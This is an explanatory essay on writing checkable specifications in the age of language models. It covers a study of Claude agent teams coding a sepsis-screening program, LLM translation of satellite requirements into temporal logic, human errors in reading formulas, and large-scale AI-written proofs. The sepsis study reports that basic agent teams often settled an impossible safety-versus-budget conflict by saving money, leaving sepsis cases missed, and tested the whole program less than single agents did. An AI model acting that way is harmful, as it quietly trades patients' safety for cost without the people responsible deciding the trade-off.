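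The researchers deliberately made these goals incompatible to see which one the agents would favour. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Catching 95% of them requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget covers only 14 treatments, so staying within it leaves at least half the sepsis cases untreated.

Each team has a manager and eight coders, all running on the same language model. The manager divides the job into eight modules and gives one to each coder. In the basic team, the coders can't message each other, although they share their files. The researchers compared this team with a single agent and with several modified teams, including these:

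- **Safety lead:** The manager makes one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file.
- **Safety document:** Before dividing the work, the manager writes a safety specification for the whole program and shares it with all the coders.

The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, in percentage points. Each figure for a single model comes from 23 to 49 runs of that arrangement, and the last row pools the runs of all five models.

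| Claude model | Single agent | Safety lead | Safety document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |
| All five models | +24.1 | +26.4 | +15.2 | +31.8 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap between a single agent and a team. Combining a lead with a document was the most reliable remedy. Having coders or the manager review each module did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped only some models.

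Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. In a statistical analysis, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the basic team, 76% of the safety lead's, and only 6% of the safety document's. The lead apparently works by making sure somebody tests and repairs the whole program, while the document seems to make coders more cautious within their own modules.

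These percentages are weaker evidence than the scores. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so differences in the scores show the effect of the arrangement. They only observed the testing and fixing, which may be correlated with other differences between runs.

The results were less clear in a second task, where the agents wrote a program that recommends 50 news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Across all five models, adding the safety lead to the basic team raised the score by only 1.5 points, adding the document raised it by 5.3, and adding both raised it by 8.5. A single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the basic team. Testing and fixing explained little of these differences.

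The second task also shows why specifications need checking before use, because no full list of 50 articles could meet either of its goals on the test data. One goal allowed at most 5% of the recommended articles to be misinformation, which means two in a full list. But the test set contained only 45 genuine articles, so a full list had to include at least five false ones. The other goal was 5 million views, and the best possible list reached about 4.3 million. The comparison between teams and single agents is still fair, since all of them faced the same limits, but these goals can't be used as a pass mark.

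In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The gaps were mostly smaller with the other models. All the models in the study are from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models could behave differently.

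### A safety specification in prose

The manager, a language model, writes the safety document in ordinary language at the start of a run, so its content can change from one run to the next. The document is not a specification in the formal sense. No tool can decide whether a program satisfies it, and it affects the result only if the coders read it and act on it. A formula has an exact meaning, but it affects the result only if software checks the work against it and rejects work that fails.

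The sepsis goal is precise enough for this. With *submit* for "the team delivers its program" and *sensitivity* for the share of sepsis cases that the program catches among patients set aside for testing, it becomes

AG (*submit* → *sensitivity* ≥ 0.95)

The test patients must include some with sepsis, or the check measures nothing. A program that treats everybody also passes, but it costs $4,000 per patient, so the engineers would want a second formula for the cost.

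No program can satisfy both formulas, and the engineers could find this out before starting any agents. In the training data, 96 of the 400 patients (24%) have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 92, which brings the average cost to at least $1,305. Somebody would have to raise the budget or accept more missed cases. In the study, the agents made that choice themselves, and the basic teams often chose to save money.

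## Translating requirements with language models, and checking the result

The manager agent in the sepsis study wrote its safety specification in prose, so no tool could check a program against it. Language models can also write specifications as formulas. If engineers could rely on those formulas, they could give the models much of the preparation that took the air traffic researchers over 1,000 hours.

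### Seventy-nine requirements for a satellite

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, tried this on software that points a satellite at the Sun after it has lost its orientation. The 38-page requirements document contains 79 requirements. A panel of experts first translated these by hand, working separately before comparing answers, and wrote formulas for 76. The other three are general summaries with nothing to check.

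The researchers' tool, AeroReq2LTL, works in three steps:

1. A program extracts each requirement from the PDF as a whole paragraph, together with the tables that describe the software's variables.
2. A language model rewrites the paragraph as a sentence with six fields: mode, condition, component, "shall", timing and action. It takes the variable names from a data dictionary.
3. Fixed rules turn the sentence into a formula. This step uses no language model, so the same sentence always produces the same formula.

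The fields closely resemble those of FRETISH, except that an author can't leave the timing empty and get "eventually" by default.

Ma and colleagues built the data dictionary from the documents of eight earlier projects, which contained 427 requirements and 635 technical terms, and aerospace engineers corrected it by hand. For example, they had to separate variables with nearly identical names, such as *flagSP* and *flagSPS*.

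One requirement covers the loss of the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If the signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must "initiate an immediate transition" to the star tracker. With shorter variable names, the tool's formula is

G ((*inertial* ∧ ¬*beidou* ∧ *timer* > 12.8) → *tracker*)

For comparison, Ma and colleagues show the kind of formula that an earlier tool, nl2spec, produces:

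G ((*a* ∧ *b*) → F *c*)

This has lost the 12.8 seconds, and it lets the computer switch a year later.

The first formula is much better, but an engineer should still question two things about it. One is the meaning of "immediate", which the tool translates as "in the same step", so software that notices the timeout and switches in the next control cycle violates the formula. In another of the paper's examples, a cycle lasts 128 milliseconds. A delay that short would hardly affect the satellite, but it would make the check fail.

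The other is the timer, a variable in the software under test. If a bug stops it from ever passing 12.8, the condition never becomes true and the formula holds vacuously. The engineers therefore need a separate property to check that the timer measures how long the signal has been missing.

A similar mapping shows how easily an inequality can be reversed. For a requirement that the satellite rotate slowly for 44.8 seconds, the paper's text gives the condition as a counter above 44.8, but one of its illustrations appears to give "at most 44.8", which would already be true when the counter starts.

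The table shows how many of the 76 formulas each method got right when it used the language model GPT-4o.

| Method | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| Direct request to the model | 27 |
| NL2LTL | 37 |
| nl2spec | 46 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the six-field template | 41 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the data dictionary | 53 |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 |

Without the template, the model mostly got the timing and logical structure wrong. It left out conditions, or the X operator that puts a mode change in the next cycle. Without the dictionary, it chose plausible but wrong variables, or split technical phrases into meaningless pieces.

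The full tool also wrote formulas for the three summaries, which should have had none. It therefore returned 79 formulas, of which 85% were correct.

Ma and colleagues passed the 67 correct formulas to a program that checks recorded runs of the satellite software, and it verified 63 of them. They knew which 67 were correct because the experts had already translated every requirement. An engineer on a new project would receive all 79 formulas without knowing which 12 were incorrect.

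The language models in the study are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the error rate is probably lower now. But the choice of model mattered less than the supporting material. The full tool got 59 formulas right even with GPT-3.5, more than any other method did with GPT-4o.

### Sentence structure and system variables

A translation tool has to work out how a sentence's parts relate in time, and also which variable each part refers to. In one example from a 2025 benchmark, a warehouse robot must always be doing at least one of three things: taking "the long chair" to the loading dock, waiting, or looking for "the glass for alcoholic beverage". The structure is easy:

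G (*p₁* ∨ *p₂* ∨ *p₃*)

Before a model checker can use this formula, somebody has to replace the placeholders with terms from the robot's software, a step researchers call grounding. The long chair becomes *bench* and the glass becomes *wine_glass*. If a tool used *cup* for the glass instead, the formula would still be well-formed but would refer to the wrong object.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores a translation's logical structure separately from its choice of variables. The benchmark fills 43 sentence patterns with terms from three settings. A fairly small translation model got the structure right every time, but general-purpose language models often chose the wrong variables.

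Most of the same researchers then built *GinSign* (Walker and colleagues, 2025), a tool for grounding, or matching English phrases to the terms that a system understands. GinSign receives the list of those terms. For each phrase, it first chooses an action, such as *deliver*. It then considers only the objects and places that fit that action, so it can't produce "deliver the loading dock to the chair".

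| Share correct | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only, best earlier system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All variables in a sentence, best general-purpose model tested | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Complete formula, Lang2LTL (an earlier system) | 59.0% | 73.6% | 38.8% |
| Complete formula, GinSign | 93.4% | 98.3% | 95.0% |

GinSign depends partly on having seen the vocabulary before. When the researchers left the warehouse out of its training, its F1 score for warehouse objects and places fell from about 98% or higher to about 65%. F1 is a measure that accounts for both wrong and missed answers. GinSign also doesn't handle numbers or time limits yet, so it couldn't ground "more than 12.8 seconds".

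In the satellite study, by contrast, removing the template worsened the results more than removing the dictionary did. This is probably because the benchmark's sentences state their timing explicitly, with phrases such as "holds in the step after that", while satellite engineers write "switches to" and expect the reader to know that this means the next cycle. A perfect score for structure on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle real requirements.

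### Three ways to score a formula

Researchers can score a translation by comparing its text with a reference formula, by testing whether the two are logically equivalent, or by trying it on sample runs. These methods can disagree. Suppose a drone must eventually land after a low-battery warning, and the reference is

G (*low* → F *land*)

There are two sample runs. In the good one, the warning comes at step 1 only, and the drone lands at step 2 and stays down. In the bad one, the warning comes at step 1 and the drone never lands. In the table, *lost* means the drone has lost its radio link, which doesn't happen in either run.

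| Candidate | Same text? | Equivalent? | Right on both runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(*low* ∧ G ¬*land*) | no | yes | yes |
| G (*low* → X *land*) | no, one letter differs | no | yes |
| F (*low* → F *land*) | no, one letter differs | no | no, accepts the bad run |
| G (*lost* → F *land*) | no, one word differs | only with placeholders | no, accepts the bad run |

An exact text match rejects all four candidates, including the correct one at the top. A score for similar wording would probably rank the correct one last.

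The second candidate wrongly requires the drone to land at the next step, but the sample runs don't reveal this error. Adding a good run in which the drone lands at step 3 would expose it. Sample runs therefore work best when they are chosen to distinguish between readings that people and models tend to confuse.

The benchmark's results probably contain an example of this problem. English and colleagues report a best score of 46.2% for complete warehouse formulas. But the best grounding method got all the variables right in only 13% of warehouse sentences, so 46.2% can't be the share of fully correct formulas. Eight of the nine scores for complete formulas equal the share of formulas that gave the right answer on both sample runs, which suggests that the scores measure that instead. If so, many of the warehouse formulas that pass name the wrong variable.

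Logical equivalence is the most reliable of the three, and a tool can decide it by searching for a run on which one formula is true and the other false. But it requires a correct reference formula, and an engineer who had one wouldn't need the translation. In practice, people have to judge a new formula by reading it or looking at runs.

### Can people catch the errors?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check specifications written in signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities such as position and speed. The 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, judged whether sets of formulas would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, they answered correctly 45% of the time.

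They also tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on faulty ones. Many were overconfident, particularly those familiar with formal methods. Both tendencies are a problem when people check a language model's work. A reviewer who approved all 79 satellite formulas would be right about 67 of them and catch none of the errors.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve people's judgment through active learning, in which participants work on the material themselves instead of only reading it. Some participants also received feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study, but these groups did not differ significantly from one that had no active learning, so the increase can't be attributed to the training.

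In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how students and researchers misunderstand linear temporal logic. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and a round of interviews, asking people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to decide whether particular runs satisfied a formula. People made the most errors when writing formulas from English. They often left out G, as though "always" were implied. Some also misread *p* U *q* as allowing *q* never to happen.

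The way a formula is written also affects how well people understand it. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarises a study in which Maoz and Shevrin tested 181 people on 59 formulas without temporal operators. People understood formulas better when they had fewer operators and no negation signs. A tool could therefore present G (*low* → F *land*) instead of the equivalent formula with two negations.

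Showing people a counterexample may help less than expected. In work included in the same report, Cunha and colleagues gave different kinds of hints to students learning the specification language Alloy. Only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved immediate performance, and none improved what the students later remembered.

Runs still seem a better basis for review than formulas alone, because an engineer who knows no formal logic can recognise that a drone never lands. But somebody has to pick runs that reveal the error, and the engineer has to know what should happen in them.

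### Forty robots and one operator

An operator in the middle of an emergency has no time to study formulas. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, therefore give operators plans to check. Their simulated swarm has 40 robots of five kinds, which search a chemical plant for fires, leaks and injured people. Each mission has the form

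*routine* ∧ G (*event₁* → F *response₁*) ∧ G (*event₂* → F *response₂*) ∧ …

where *event₁* might mean that a robot has detected a fire and *response₁* that the swarm has put it out. A planner uses the formula to work out which orders of tasks it allows, then divides the tasks among groups of robots.

The language model breaks each task into steps, such as fetching water and spraying it, and usually suggests alternatives. The operator confirms or corrects these, and an optimisation program assigns the steps to individual robots. In a test with eight real robots, the mission formula put casualties first, then major fires, then minor fires and a leaking tank.

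The system completed 96% of its tasks in simulation, compared with 76% for the best alternative. The operator's checks improved the plans a lot, since a plan can follow every rule about order and still be a poor way to put out a fire. When the researchers removed these checks, the module that generates plans still had a 100% success rate, but the average quality of its plans, measured against plans by experts, fell from 9.8 to 5.9. The number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4.

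The formula also has gaps that reviewing plans cannot fix. It has no deadlines, so a response that comes after the fire has burned out still counts. If the robots' cameras miss an injured person, nothing triggers the event, and the formula requires no rescue. If two fires share an event variable, one response can satisfy the formula for both, much as one reply could count for two calls in the financial planner.

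The results also assume that the robots carry out each step reliably and never lose contact. Chen and colleagues call the first assumption optimistic and note that communications often fail in disasters.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Language models have improved much more clearly at writing proofs than at translating requirements. A small program can check every step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. No similar program can reject a well-formed formula that misstates the requirement.

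Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years.

The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, causing a memory error or failing an assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). The guarantee applies to the compiled program in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

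OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

A program automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests for chosen functions into 239 formal specifications. These specifications require that the code not crash, which means the same thing for almost any program.

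It is also a weak requirement. A library that decodes GPS messages could satisfy it and still return the wrong position every time, unless its programmers had added an assertion that catches the mistake. A drone that used the library would then fly to the wrong place even though the library had no memory errors.

The project also produced a stronger result for zlib, a widely used compression format. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard. This property concerns what the code computes, and the project could prove it because engineers had agreed decades ago on the correct output.

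### Does specification become the scarcer work?

These results support the claim that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing specifications, since the number of proofs grew fastest where specifications already existed. In the air traffic studies, where model checkers did the proving, people already spent far longer on the inputs than computers spent on the checks, according to Rozier's figures. Easier proofs would have saved those teams little time. They would help much more with work like the safety proof for ACAS X, which took theorem-proving experts hundreds of hours.

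Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will become defining the right properties, but considers this far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true for "do not crash", but less convincing for a rule such as "endanger nobody", where the hard part was deciding what the words should mean.

Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, doubts that most systems have a specification that anyone could write. Its article *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, encryption libraries and operating-system kernels are unusual because their users agree on what these should do and can state it in fairly simple mathematics. It predicts that if proofs became easy to produce, engineers would soon verify all of these and then be stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they want other systems to do.

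The article's main example is PDF. Programs that open PDF files try to repair faulty ones so that users don't blame the program, and each does it differently. Galois spent several years formalising the format with the organisation that maintains the standard. The resulting specification matched neither what real programs do nor what the researchers thought programs should do.

Galois also reports that clients asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour often don't know, because they have never thought about the situation. The company therefore favours partial specifications that are useful at once, as test cases are. The 123-library project fits that advice, since it turned existing tests into proofs. Galois is more hopeful in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, where it argues that verification can scale if AI can automate the proofs. The two articles are compatible if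 the proofs concern limited properties such as memory safety.

Chechik and colleagues report that many researchers at a 2025 seminar on specification engineering at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany expected specifications to be essential when AI writes the code. But the participants couldn't agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of what a program should do, while others would count almost anything engineers produce, including the code itself. The group eventually decided to discuss what makes a specification good, such as whether people can read and analyse it.

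They also differed on how far to rely on language models. One working group saw promise in using a model as a judge where no other test of correctness exists. Another strongly rejected using models for verification and wanted them used only to write, explain and compare specifications. That group also warned against having the same model write both the code and its specification, since it could make the same mistake in both.

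A third group thought people without expertise in a field should not use a model to help them describe it formally, because they can't tell when the model is wrong. The group did recommend the practice to experts, for example to find failures they had overlooked.

Castillo-Effen, of Lockheed, questioned whether formalising requirements is translation. In a study of search-and-rescue drone design, people received the same goals and constraints as teams of language-model agents. The agents wrote well-formed documents, but they settled details too early and changed the meaning of terms. Castillo-Effen calls these documents "specifictions". The people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalised it.

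Engineers can make some use of both views by asking several different models to translate a requirement, then having a tool test whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the engineers can look at a run on which they differ. For the satellite, that run might show the computer switching to the star tracker one cycle after the timeout, and the engineers would have to decide whether "immediate" allows that delay.
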